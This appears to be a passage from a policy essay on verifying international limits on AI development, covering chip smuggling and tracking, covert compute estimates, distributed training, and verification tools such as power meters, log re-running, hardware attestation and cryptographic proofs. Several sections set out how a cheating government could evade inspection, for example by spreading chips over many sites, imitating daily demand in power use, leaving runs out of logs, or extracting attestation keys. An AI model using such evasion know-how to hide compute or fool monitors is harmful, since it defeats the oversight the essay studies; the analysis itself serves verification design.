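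American law doesn't yet require any of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require security mechanisms in the most powerful AI chips before export, possibly including regular location checks, and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A congressional committee has since urged Congress to pass it, but CSET's report treats a mandate as a choice policymakers have yet to make. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* stresses that BIS has little money for enforcement. Officials have meanwhile relied on an older method, secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*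 (2025).

### Searching for hidden buildings

Inspectors could instead look for the data centres where missing chips would have to run. If all 330,000 untraced H100-equivalents were in one place and drew 460 MW, they would use about a tenth as much power as New York City. But an aluminium smelter that makes 300,000 tonnes a year draws about the same, and China has many smelters. A cheat could make a data centre look from above like a factory that uses a lot of electricity.

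Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, which infrared satellites can detect if it escapes into the air from the roof. The heat would be harder to detect if the owner piped it into a river or built next to a power station. A large nuclear plant already releases around 2,000 MW of waste heat, so another 460 MW would be easy to miss. Grid records would help, but a government hiding the chips probably controls the grid.

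Satellites are much better at estimating the capacity of a data centre that analysts already know about. Epoch used satellite images and Amazon's own statements to estimate the number of chips at the company's sites in Indiana and Mississippi. It has also estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Nobody was hiding these sites. Satellites had also photographed North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex for years, but no one had publicly identified what was in one of its buildings until 2010, when North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall there with about 2,000 centrifuges.

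Splitting the chips among many sites makes them harder to find. At 5,000 chips per site, the 330,000 would fill 66 buildings drawing about 7 MW each, which is unremarkable for a factory. Spies and whistleblowers might then be more useful than satellites, because 66 sites need many technicians, any of whom could reveal what they know.

Scher and Thiergart, then both at MIRI, conclude that inspectors should mainly follow chips. Developers are getting better at training one model across many data centres, so finding the biggest ones may not be enough, and hidden ones may be hard to detect. Chips are also closer than buildings to what an agreement would regulate, and they come through a narrow supply chain that governments can watch. Inspectors would find each chip once, at the factory or in a declared data centre, and then use cameras or location checks to make sure it stays put. Physical visits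 could begin immediately, if the host allowed them, while engineers worked on secure location checks. Scher and Thiergart would still search for data centres but expect to rely less on that search.

The reasoning is convincing for chips that are under inspection from the start. For chips sold earlier, it depends on records that smugglers have spent years falsifying. When the records stop, searching for the buildings that house the chips may be the only way to find them.

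### Trying it in one country

A trial inventory would test the 98.5% figure far better than another model could. Malaysia would be a good place to try one because of the mismatch in its trade figures and the presence of Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia and the other suppliers would provide the serial numbers of every AI chip they had shipped to the country or sold to companies operating there. Owners would declare what they held, and inspectors would visit, test a random sample and trace the rest through resale records. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes a set of simpler checks that officials could introduce in about a year.

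The organisers should also have a separate team hide a few thousand chips beforehand, with forged papers and the government's permission, and not tell the inspectors how many. The trial would then measure the share of recorded chips that inspectors found and the share of hidden ones. If inspectors could locate only 95% of the recorded chips with a cooperative host, nobody should expect 98.5% from a worldwide search that some governments were resisting. If they found more than 99% of the recorded chips and most of the hidden ones, Plan A's figure would be much more believable.

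A trial in Malaysia can't settle the question about Huawei, because Malaysia doesn't make Ascend chips. That question would require a second trial, in China, where inspectors would compare one year of Huawei's production logs with the memory and processor dies its suppliers say they delivered.

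## How much could be built with hidden or ordinary hardware?

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that figure stays roughly constant because it depends on physics. The equivalent for AI would be the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model before inspectors noticed. That number depends on how long the builder can stay hidden, and it falls whenever researchers find a way to train with less compute.

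### A run on 150,000 hidden chips

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose a government has hidden 150,000 H100s, a little under half of the untraced 1.5% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40% utilisation (the share of a chip's rated speed that the training run achieves), they together perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The hidden chips could repeat that run in about 96 days, and they would pass MIRI's absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under five hours. Smugglers have probably already brought more chips than this into China, since the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000.

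*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds, however, that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a leading run in October 2026 would be about seven times the size of Grok 4's, and the hidden chips would need two years to complete it. Few developers would start a run that long, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods and still finish first. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. In nine months, the 150,000 chips could do about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly three times Grok 4's total.

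So a hidden project of this size could reproduce an old frontier model but would struggle to match a new one. That is tolerable if lawful developers keep advancing. Under an agreement that halts frontier development, as MIRI's would, the hidden project would only have to match the last lawful models, and any further progress would put it ahead.

### How fast the requirement shrinks

Suppose a training run today needs every AI chip in the world, and a cheater holds 1.5% of them. The cheater can match the run once better methods have cut the compute required by a factor of 67. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 67 ÷ ln g years. The wait depends heavily on g, and researchers' estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten.

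The lowest of the usual estimates, that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). They took more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's errors in predicting text depend on its size, its training data and its date. The effect of the date shows how much less compute a newer model needs for the same error rate. Scher and Thiergart use this figure to show that a training run needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

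*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a year of better methods improves a model about as much as a sixfold increase in training compute. It puts the results of many different tests on one scale of ability, then separates the effect of compute from the effect of time. Multiplying training compute by 2.72 adds 0.168 units of ability, while a year of better methods, with compute held fixed, adds 0.297 units. The sixfold estimate is 2.72 raised to the power 0.297/0.168. Its weak point is the 0.168 figure, which comes from comparing related models of different sizes. Depending on which of three model families is used, the yearly factor is anywhere from 1 to 50.

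MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16× to 60× per year. It fits a line to only those models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given ability with the least compute. It also counts gains from post-training, the rounds that follow basic training, which Ho and colleagues left out. Post-training improved greatly in those years, so a higher figure than theirs is unsurprising.

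MIRI's figure is probably somewhat inflated. Newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the tests, or on the test questions themselves. Many also compute for longer before they answer, which training FLOP don't measure, and some were trained on the outputs of stronger models. But a covert project would try to catch up by any means available and could use most of these shortcuts too, so the right number for such a project may be closer to MIRI's than to Ho's.

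| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait until 1.5% of the stock can match all of it | H100s needed to repeat Grok 4 in one year, after two years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 3.8 years | 4,400 |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2.3 years | 1,100 |
| 16× (MIRI, low) | 1.5 years | 155 |
| 60× (MIRI, high) | 1.0 year | 11 |

With the methods of 2025, the last column would start at about 40,000 H100s. So a "significant quantity" of compute exists for a given date, model and time in hiding, but a figure written into an agreement would soon be out of date. The 11 is not a realistic number of chips, because 11 H100s couldn't hold a model of 500 billion weights in memory while training it.

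A better reason to distrust the small numbers is that new methods help large runs far more than small ones, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The threefold estimate implies a gain of about 22,000 times over a decade. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20 times, less than the 32 times that hardware improved over the same period. Most of the measured gain at frontier scale came from a single change, the switch from an older design to the transformer. This makes hobbyists less worrying, but 150,000 H100s can still train at a scale where the new methods help.

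Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls all the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" and says that relaxing some of their statistical assumptions can change them nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithm research would miss the main source of that progress unless it also covered datasets, which are easy to copy.

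### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

The AI Futures Project is aware of these trends and assumes that a covert project could have substantial hidden hardware. According to a reader's comment on its *Plan A* research agenda, the median estimate for a Chinese covert project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That many chips could repeat Grok 4's training in ten days. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks a covert effort would take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten.

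The table gives the time until a cheat can repeat a run that somebody else has already done, while Plan A gives the time until the cheat sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster. For that, the cheat would have to go well past anything that existed when the deal began, and do much of the research itself.

AI laboratories need chips to test many methods before a large run and, in an intelligence explosion, to run the AI systems that do the research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. A commenter under Zvi's review, evidently one of the plan's authors, says a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the same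 relationship holds for a thirtyfold cut, progress that would have taken a leading laboratory one year would take the covert project about 14 years, or between 6 and 22 across the 80% range. The commenter sees around a 10% chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly decays by then.

History gives some support to the idea that research needs a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances and some small tests by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. The team reports that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. The transformer, for example, would have looked much less impressive to someone with only enough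 chips for tiny models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the opposite possibility, that AI could keep improving on the same chips. Once AI systems can do all the research, they might write software that makes them better researchers, then use that ability to write even better software. If that loop can sustain itself, Forethought argues, hardware limits no longer prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly, and Plan A's decade could shrink to months. No AI can yet do all the research, so the evidence about this loop is indirect.

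The other big assumption is that Plan A slows algorithmic progress everywhere, since a covert project could read the published research. By the catch-up formula, a project with 1.5% of today's stock would need ten years to match the whole stock only if the compute required for a given ability fell by no more than about 1.5 times a year. That rate is half the lowest estimate in the table, and the agreement would have to keep progress that slow for the entire decade.

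One reader of the plan, commenting on the AI Futures Project's pages, thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants criminal penalties for sharing such work. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such a method. A third option is to let algorithms improve but restrict the supply of chips much more severely. One participant in the discussion guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

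The human brain makes it hard to rule out a shortcut to advanced AI that needs far less compute. A reader of the research agenda puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as one H100. Such estimates vary by several orders of magnitude, but if this one is right, a person reaches the age of 30 after about 10²⁴ operations, which is also MIRI's limit for a training run. This comparison makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the great deal of work evolution did beforehand. The commenter under Zvi's review answers that people haveَlong tried to design brain-like AI without success, and that sudden advances using far less compute than frontier systems are rare. That is a reasonable ground for thinking a shortcut unlikely in any one year, but a weaker one over the several decades that MIRI might want its halt to last.

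### Spreading a run over many sites

Anyone hiding 150,000 chips would prefer to spread them across several buildings, but in ordinary training the chips have to exchange their adjustments to the weights at every step. For a model with 500 billion weights, one full set of adjustments is about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. A run can take several hundred thousand steps. At 500,000 steps, the transfers alone would take more than a century.

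Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites with much less communication. Under a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites merge their changes. Merging every 500 steps cuts the communication time from a century to about three months, or to nine days with a ten-gigabit line. The copies diverge between merges, which makes the final model somewhat worse.

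*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from volunteers who pool machines over the internet. The companies are far ahead. Google trained some of its Gemini models across several data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that others could train frontier models this way. Companies spread training across sites to get enough electricity. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said some sites could readily support one gigawatt but five would "take some work". These data centres are big, and each has an owner whom inspectors can visit.

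Volunteer projects have no such owner, but they are small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* lists the largest, including a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research, and finds that they used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, highlights Epoch's finding that the compute used in internet runs is growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the gap would close in about five years. They probably won't, because it's easy to grow quickly from a small base, and a volunteer project that reached Grok 4's scale would still need some 40,000 H100s for a year. Spreading those chips across many sites would make them harder to find but wouldn't reduce the number needed.

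A covert government project would fall between the two. If it spread 330,000 H100s over the 66 buildings considered earlier, with 5,000 in each, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 44 days. With 1,000 merges during the run, each site would send roughly a terabyte an hour, no more than a busy video service sends, so inspectors would have little chance of spotting the run by its internet traffic.

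Much smaller sites are limited by memory. For low-communication training of this kind, each site must hold a full copy of the model and the records that training keeps about every weight. At 16 bytes per weight, that takes 8 terabytes, the memory of about 100 H100s. Clusters of 16 H100s, which MIRI would leave unregistered, would have to train a smaller model or split one copy across several clusters. Splitting a copy means passing intermediate results between clusters for every piece of text, so slow connections would delay training much more.

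### Phones and gaming cards

Plan A's estimate that one frontier training run would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers is about right as arithmetic. Half a billion devices are around 5% of the world's total. If each could perform 10¹² operations a second and the run used a tenth of that capacity, they could repeat Grok 4's training in 116 days.

Practical obstacles would make training on phones much harder than the arithmetic suggests. Storing a model with 500 billion weights would fill the memory of over 100 phones. These would have to exchange results over home and mobile connections while their owners moved around, ran down the batteries and switched them off. Astral Codex Ten notes that communication delays and memory limits make small chips far less useful than their speed ratings imply. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the AI researcher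 Ege Erdil calls training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers "almost impossible". Criminals' networks of hijacked computers are also far too small. In 2024 the FBI's director described one with 19 million internet addresses as probably the largest ever.

Gaming cards are a more realistic worry. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's rated speed. In a year, 240,000 of these cards could repeat Grok 4's training run if they reached the same utilisation, which they can't today because they have less memory and slower links. But a government could buy that many through shell companies and put them in proper data centres with good networks, which would avoid most of the difficulties with phones. Any rule that exempts consumer hardware would need to specify how it treats very large purchases.

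### Why training FLOP are becoming a worse measure

FLOP thresholds are based on the assumption that the largest part of the computing goes into one countable training run. That is less true of reinforcement learning, the further training in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Most of the computing there is inference, which produces the attempts, and only a small part goes into adjusting the weights.

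The owner of an existing model with 500 billion weights could have it write 100 billion tokens of attempted solutions. At two FLOP per weight per token, this takes 10²³ FLOP. Training the model on the best 1% of those tokens, at six FLOP per weight per token, adds 3 × 10²¹. The work falls below MIRI's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP if inspectors count only the training, but slightly exceeds MIRI's limit of 10²³ for upgrading old models if they count both steps. Under its 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI law, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate such data, and an international agreement would have to do the same.

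Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across separate sites. The machines that produce attempts need only an occasional fresh copy of the weights, and they send back text, which is tiny compared with the weights. In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a model of 32 billion weights this way on computers around the world. A machine producing attempts looks to an outsider much like one answering customers.

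Inference can also make a model more useful without further training. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can use compute during deployment to improve a system's outputs. For example, a model might try a programming problem a thousand times and submit the version that passes the tests. So if two countries could hold identical models that complied with every threshold, the one with more chips would still get better results. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and less well for judging a legal argument. But coding tasks include cyberattacks and much of AI research.

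Training compute is still a fair way to judge which new models deserve attention, because the reasoning ability that long inference relies on comes from training. But it is a poor measure of how much a country can do with those models.

### Moving the threshold

MIRI's thresholds are provisional because a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable models over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a hundredth of Grok 4's total, although the two models were released only a month apart.

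The obvious remedy is to lower the limits as methods improve, and EU law already lets the Commission change its compute thresholds for this reason. But lower limits would cover more people. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year and the reporting threshold followed it down from 10²² FLOP, the threshold would be below 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after three years. One H100 can do that much computation in 32 hours, for under $50 at the rental price assumed earlier, so students would have to file reports with an international inspectorate. If the threshold stayed where it was, anyone with about $10,000 could soon train something that had once needed approval. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring has to cover either more and more compute over time or a great deal from the start.

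Governments could instead limit the total compute a company uses for research. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, mention a rule that would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. A company with a million H100s would then have 200,000 for research, more than the hidden project has in total, so lawful research could stay ahead. Companies couldn't evade the limit by splitting one large run into several small ones, and it would also cover compute used for experiments and for generating data. But inspectors would need to tell research from customer service, which is difficult because reinforcement learning makes the two look alike.

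### Experiments that would narrow the range

Yearly tests could narrow the disagreement about efficiency quite cheaply. An independent laboratory would try to match the same older model each year with as little compute as possible. It would train from random weights, use no outputs from other models, and test the result on questions no developer has seen. A second team would do the same with every shortcut allowed. The first result would measure progress in methods and data, and the second would measure how fast a cheat could catch up. Repeating both tests at several scales would show whether small projects really gain so little.

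The amount of compute that research needs is harder to test and matters more for Plan A. The AI Futures Project lists it among its open questions, along with how much a limit on large experiments would slow software improvement. A company or government could give two equally good teams the same published research and AI assistants, but give one team a tenth of the chips, and time how long each took to reach a set improvement. One lucky idea could decide a single trial, so the organisers would need several pairs of teams. If the smaller teams typically took six times as long, Plan A's decade would look realistic. If they took only twice as long, then by the same calculation a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute would need less than three years to match one year of the laboratory's progress.

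## Can the use of chips be checked without exposing secrets?

Under any of the proposed agreements, most AI chips would be in declared data centres, where inspectors know what hardware is present but not what it is being used for. A company can use 20,000 H100s to answer customers' questions one day and start a forbidden training run on them the next, with no visible change to the building. An inspector has to establish that no such run took place without learning the model's weights, the training data, the company's methods or what its customers typed. The owner has good reason to worry about leaks, because the inspector may work for a rival government and the weights fit on a portable drive.

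Baker and four co-authors divide this work into four tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. For declared work, inspectors check that a model came from the training its owner describes, and that it has the required properties, such as a low score on a test of dangerous skills. For undeclared work, they check that all the capacity of known data centres is accounted for, and that no data centres are hidden. The last task depends on counting chips, while the other three depend on seeing inside the computation or finding a good substitute for that.

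### Cameras, bills and power meters

Cameras and visiting inspectors need no new technology and cost little beyond wages. They can confirm that nobody has added servers, opened a sealed cabinet or run a new cable between two halls. But they can't identify a chip doing forbidden work, because it looks the same as the other chips. They also reveal the layout of the site and who works there.

Cloud companies' billing records give more information about how chips are used. They list which chips a customer rented and for how long, how the chips were connected, and how much power they drew. A customer who rents 10,000 linked chips for three months is probably training an AI model. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts these records in the first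 group. But the records don't cover companies that train on their own chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could have them falsified.

Power meters work at any site. Training runs keep many chips working in step, so they use a large and fairly steady amount of power, while the power used for serving customers tends to rise and fall with the customers' day. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy by combining power readings with data on network traffic and how busy the chips are.

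Even so, most alarms could be false. If one job in a hundred is training and the software errs 5% of the time in both directions, only about one alarm in six will be right. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it, or published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power alone. Climate simulations also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so they could be mistaken for training. A company hiding a training run could slow it every night to imitate the usual drop in customer demand. Meters are cheap and reveal little except how busy a company is, but they are more useful for deciding where to inspect than for identifying what is running there.

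### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by slowing the links between chips, as MIRI's agreement would allow. A server with eight H100s can usually send 3.2 terabits a second over its network connections, so it needs 2.5 seconds to send the terabyte of adjustments from one step of training a 500-billion-weight model. Capped at one gigabit a second, it would need over two hours for each step. The cap would hardly slow answers to customers' questions, because text takes up so little space.

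Very large models don't fit on one server, so the cap can't apply to every cable. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have proposed a "fixed set", in which chips communicate at full speed within a small group and slowly with everything outside it. This exposes no secrets. The equipment is ordinary, though inspectors would have to make sure nobody secretly reconnected the fast cables. The main drawback is that owners who want to train permitted models need the fast links too.

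A cap on connections also works only to the extent that training needs fast ones. DiLoCo and similar methods already reduce that need, and reinforcement learning reduces it further because the cap deliberately allows the work of generating attempts.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could learn much more by repeating some of the work. The data centre would keep a log that divides everything its chips do into short segments and records the program, inputs and output of each. The inspectors would get fingerprints, as in Shavit's scheme, but of every log entry, so the owner couldn't change the log later. They would pick segments at random only after receiving the fingerprints, then run those segments again and check that the outputs match and that the programs were permitted.

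Suppose 1% of the segments belong to a forbidden run and inspectors re-run 300. The chance that none of the 300 is forbidden is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of picking at least one forbidden segment. For a given forbidden share, the size of the data centre makes almost no difference to this result.

A large data centre could pass MIRI's absolute limit with less than 1% of a year's work. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could do it in 35 hours, which is 0.4% of a year's work. Checking 300 segments would then give about a 70% chance of catching the run, and inspectors would need to check about 750 to get back to 95%.

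The calculation assumes that inspectors choose segments at random, after the owner has handed over the fingerprints, and that they can recognise a forbidden segment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists how to detect code and data designed to fool this kind of check among the unsolved problems. Above all, the calculation assumes that the log covers all the work. If the owner leaves the forbidden run out, inspectors could re-run every logged segment and find nothing wrong.

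Inspectors could catch omissions by adding up the logged work and comparing it with what the chips could have done, as estimated from power use and other measurements. Like the material balance for nuclear material, this check is limited by measurement error. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the owner of 20,000 H100s could hide the work of 1,000 of them, enough to reach MIRI's absolute limit in 29 days.

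The owner could also make the log overstate how much work the chips did. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which someone declares a large model but fills it with zeros or simple patterns, so that running it takes far less work than its size implies. The log would show the chips as busy when they had time for something else. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine the model's weights or have a trusted machine do it.

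Devices that tap the cables between servers would make omissions harder, because they would record traffic whether or not the owner logs it. Both governments would vet the devices, which would compare the traffic with the declared work. They could miss a job that ran on a single server, but such a job would be small.

The computing time needed for re-running depends on the size of a segment. If a segment is an hour's work by all 20,000 chips, a checking cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 20 hours to repeat one segment and 250 days to repeat 300. If a segment is ten minutes' work by one eight-chip server, a single server could repeat all 300 in 50 hours. But the inspectors would also need a record of everything that server received from the others during those ten minutes, which could be 240 terabytes at full network speed. Shorter segments would reduce the amount of data to record, as would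 a tap that recorded only a few secretly chosen moments.

Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such additions, often in an order that varies from run to run. Inspectors can require software that keeps the order the same, although one such system, Verde, slowed high-precision work on a single chip by 58–98%, according to Song. Or they can accept small differences and risk missing cheating that changes the results just as little.

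Checks that accept small differences seem to work quite well on replies to customers. One method, TOPLOC, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (fragments of text) and checks them against a fresh run on other hardware. Another, DiFR, distinguishes a model from a cruder compressed copy of itself almost perfectly. These methods were built to catch a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model, which is easier to catch than a government disguising a training run.

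Re-running also exposes secrets because, as Song points out, the checker needs the weights, the customer's text and the random numbers used to pick each word. Baker and his co-authors would therefore do the checking on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have examined and jointly guard. It could sit inside the data centre, so that the weights never left the site, and report only whether a segment passed. The chips for such a cluster exist, but Baker and his co-authors list making one that two rival intelligence services both trust as work still to do.

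### Reports signed by the chip

If a chip could report reliably on its own work, inspectors wouldn't need a second cluster. Some of the technology for this is already in commercial use. In a process called attestation, a protected component takes a fingerprint of each piece of software before loading it when the machine starts, then signs the list of fingerprints with a secret key stored in the hardware. A related set of features, Confidential Computing, encrypts the contents of memory so that even the machine's operator can't read them.

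A signed report shows that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. It discloses little, because the inspector sees fingerprints rather than code. The loss of output is also modest. On an H100, according to Song, the protection reduced output by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes how Google's Private AI Compute gives a program its credentials only after the machine has passed such a check. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched a similar design in 2025, in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine whose software matches.

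These systems protect customers from hackers and from a cloud company's own staff. A treaty would need protection against the owner of the machine, who can take it to a laboratory and keep it there. In October 2025, academics in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that sign the reports, and showed that an attacker could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. With a stolen key, a cheat can make a computer report that it is running approved software while it runs something else.

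Chinese officials would also have to believe that Nvidia hadn't built a back door into its chips for American intelligence, and American officials would have to believe that Huawei hadn't built one for Chinese intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing the designs of the security components, then scanning finished chips to check that they match. Nobody yet has a dependable way to check whole shipments like this.

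Attestation identifies software, whereas an agreement with a FLOP limit needs a count of operations. Ansari compares three designs for a meter in the hardware:

- **Existing counters.** H100s already count their operations and record traffic and power use. This is the cheapest option and the least secure, because the counters were made for finding faults and ordinary chip software can reach them.
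- **Many small blocks.** Thousands of tiny security circuits would each reduce an allowance as the chip works and stop it when the allowance ran out. With fewer than 40,000 transistors in each, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. A cheat would have to disable a great many of them, but they would be spread over the chip with no protective case.
- **A guard processor.** A second processor would share a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and inspect every instruction and all data going in or out. It could avoid counting the same work twice. It would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

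Ansari would use the existing counters where companies cooperate and the guard processor where they might not. The meters designed for governance have no working prototypes.

### FlashProve and mathematical proof

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip, its maker or the operator. The type that has made the most progress is the zkSNARK, a short file that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. An AI provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then sends with each reply a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced the reply.

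To make the proof, the prover first writes the whole calculation as equations that link each number to the next. The prover then encodes all the numbers so that a single false step would spoil a large part of the encoding, fixes the result with a fingerprint, and has to reveal a few randomly chosen places. If those places are consistent, the checker can be almost certain about the rest. *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that the leading example uses Reed–Solomon codes, which also let scratched CDs play.

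That leading example is FlashProve, which Anthropic released on 2 November 2026. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Roy Rinberg and colleagues suggest that such proofs could have commercial uses and also help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. The figures below are from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

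| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 with one |
| Speed of proving on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Preparation for each model | 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Extra chip time, compared with common software for running models | About 72 times overall, 94 times at the heaviest load |

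An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figure, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would take about nine seconds. But a service handling a trillion tokens a day would still need about 105,000 H100s just to make the proofs, which would fill 18 petabytes of storage daily.

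FlashProve can't yet handle conversations longer than 1,024 tokens, and it works only with models that use part of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the model's design, and Infobae notes that the time taken to make a proof might leak something about the weights. Its proofs cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies serve models that use rounded decimals. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that when the team compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, none matched that version's first choice of token all the way through. So an honest company couldn't simply attach proofs to the service it already runs.

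The bigger difficulty for a treaty is that the proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular reply. Every proof would still be valid if the company were also training a forbidden model on the next row of servers, or on the same chips an hour later. Song says that a proof from FlashProve-Next, a related system, shows that the provider has a record of a correct calculation, but not which chip did the work.

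Researchers could in principle prove facts about training instead. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions groups working on proofs of how much compute a training run used. If such a proof took 70 times as much compute as the training, the 130-day run on 20,000 H100s would need another 1.4 million H100s working alongside it, about 6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The proof would still cover only a run the company chose to declare. To prove that there was no other run, inspectors would have to account for all the chips all the time, and for that they would still need the log and the power meter.

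Proofs can take less computation if the checker accepts weaker assurance. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the provider commit to a log of the calculation, which it then can't change, and reveal only random parts of it. For models up to 7 billion weights, this cut the time to make a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Song also proves random samples, using the calculation as companies actually run it, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Even with this weaker check, proving a reply from a very small model took about 103 times as long as producing it, so Song suggests proving only 1% of replies.

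Proofs that take little compute can also leak secrets. *Sable* calculates that about 20,000 of its own proofs, which don't hide everything, would reveal a secret model's weights. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day and proves each request of 1,024 tokens would produce that many proofs in about two seconds.

### Six layers

Baker and his co-authors doubt that states should rely on any one of these methods. Drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, they propose six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone if fully developed, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

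| Layer | What it would contribute | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most precise record of what each chip did | Extracted keys, untrustworthy makers, old chips without the features |
| Taps on the links between chips | A check on declared work that the owner doesn't control | Traffic disguised as permitted work; the strongest versions need new hardware |
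| Power meters and similar sensors, with re-running | A comparison between logged work and total capacity | Errors in the estimate; programs built to fool the re-run |
| Whistleblowers | Reports of anything staff know about | A small or loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Leads from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Good secrecy; evidence that other countries can't check |

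Taps and sensors can be added to chips already in service, but a chip without secure features may need to be replaced. Because millions of chips are already installed, the second and third layers have a practical advantage in the first years of an agreement.

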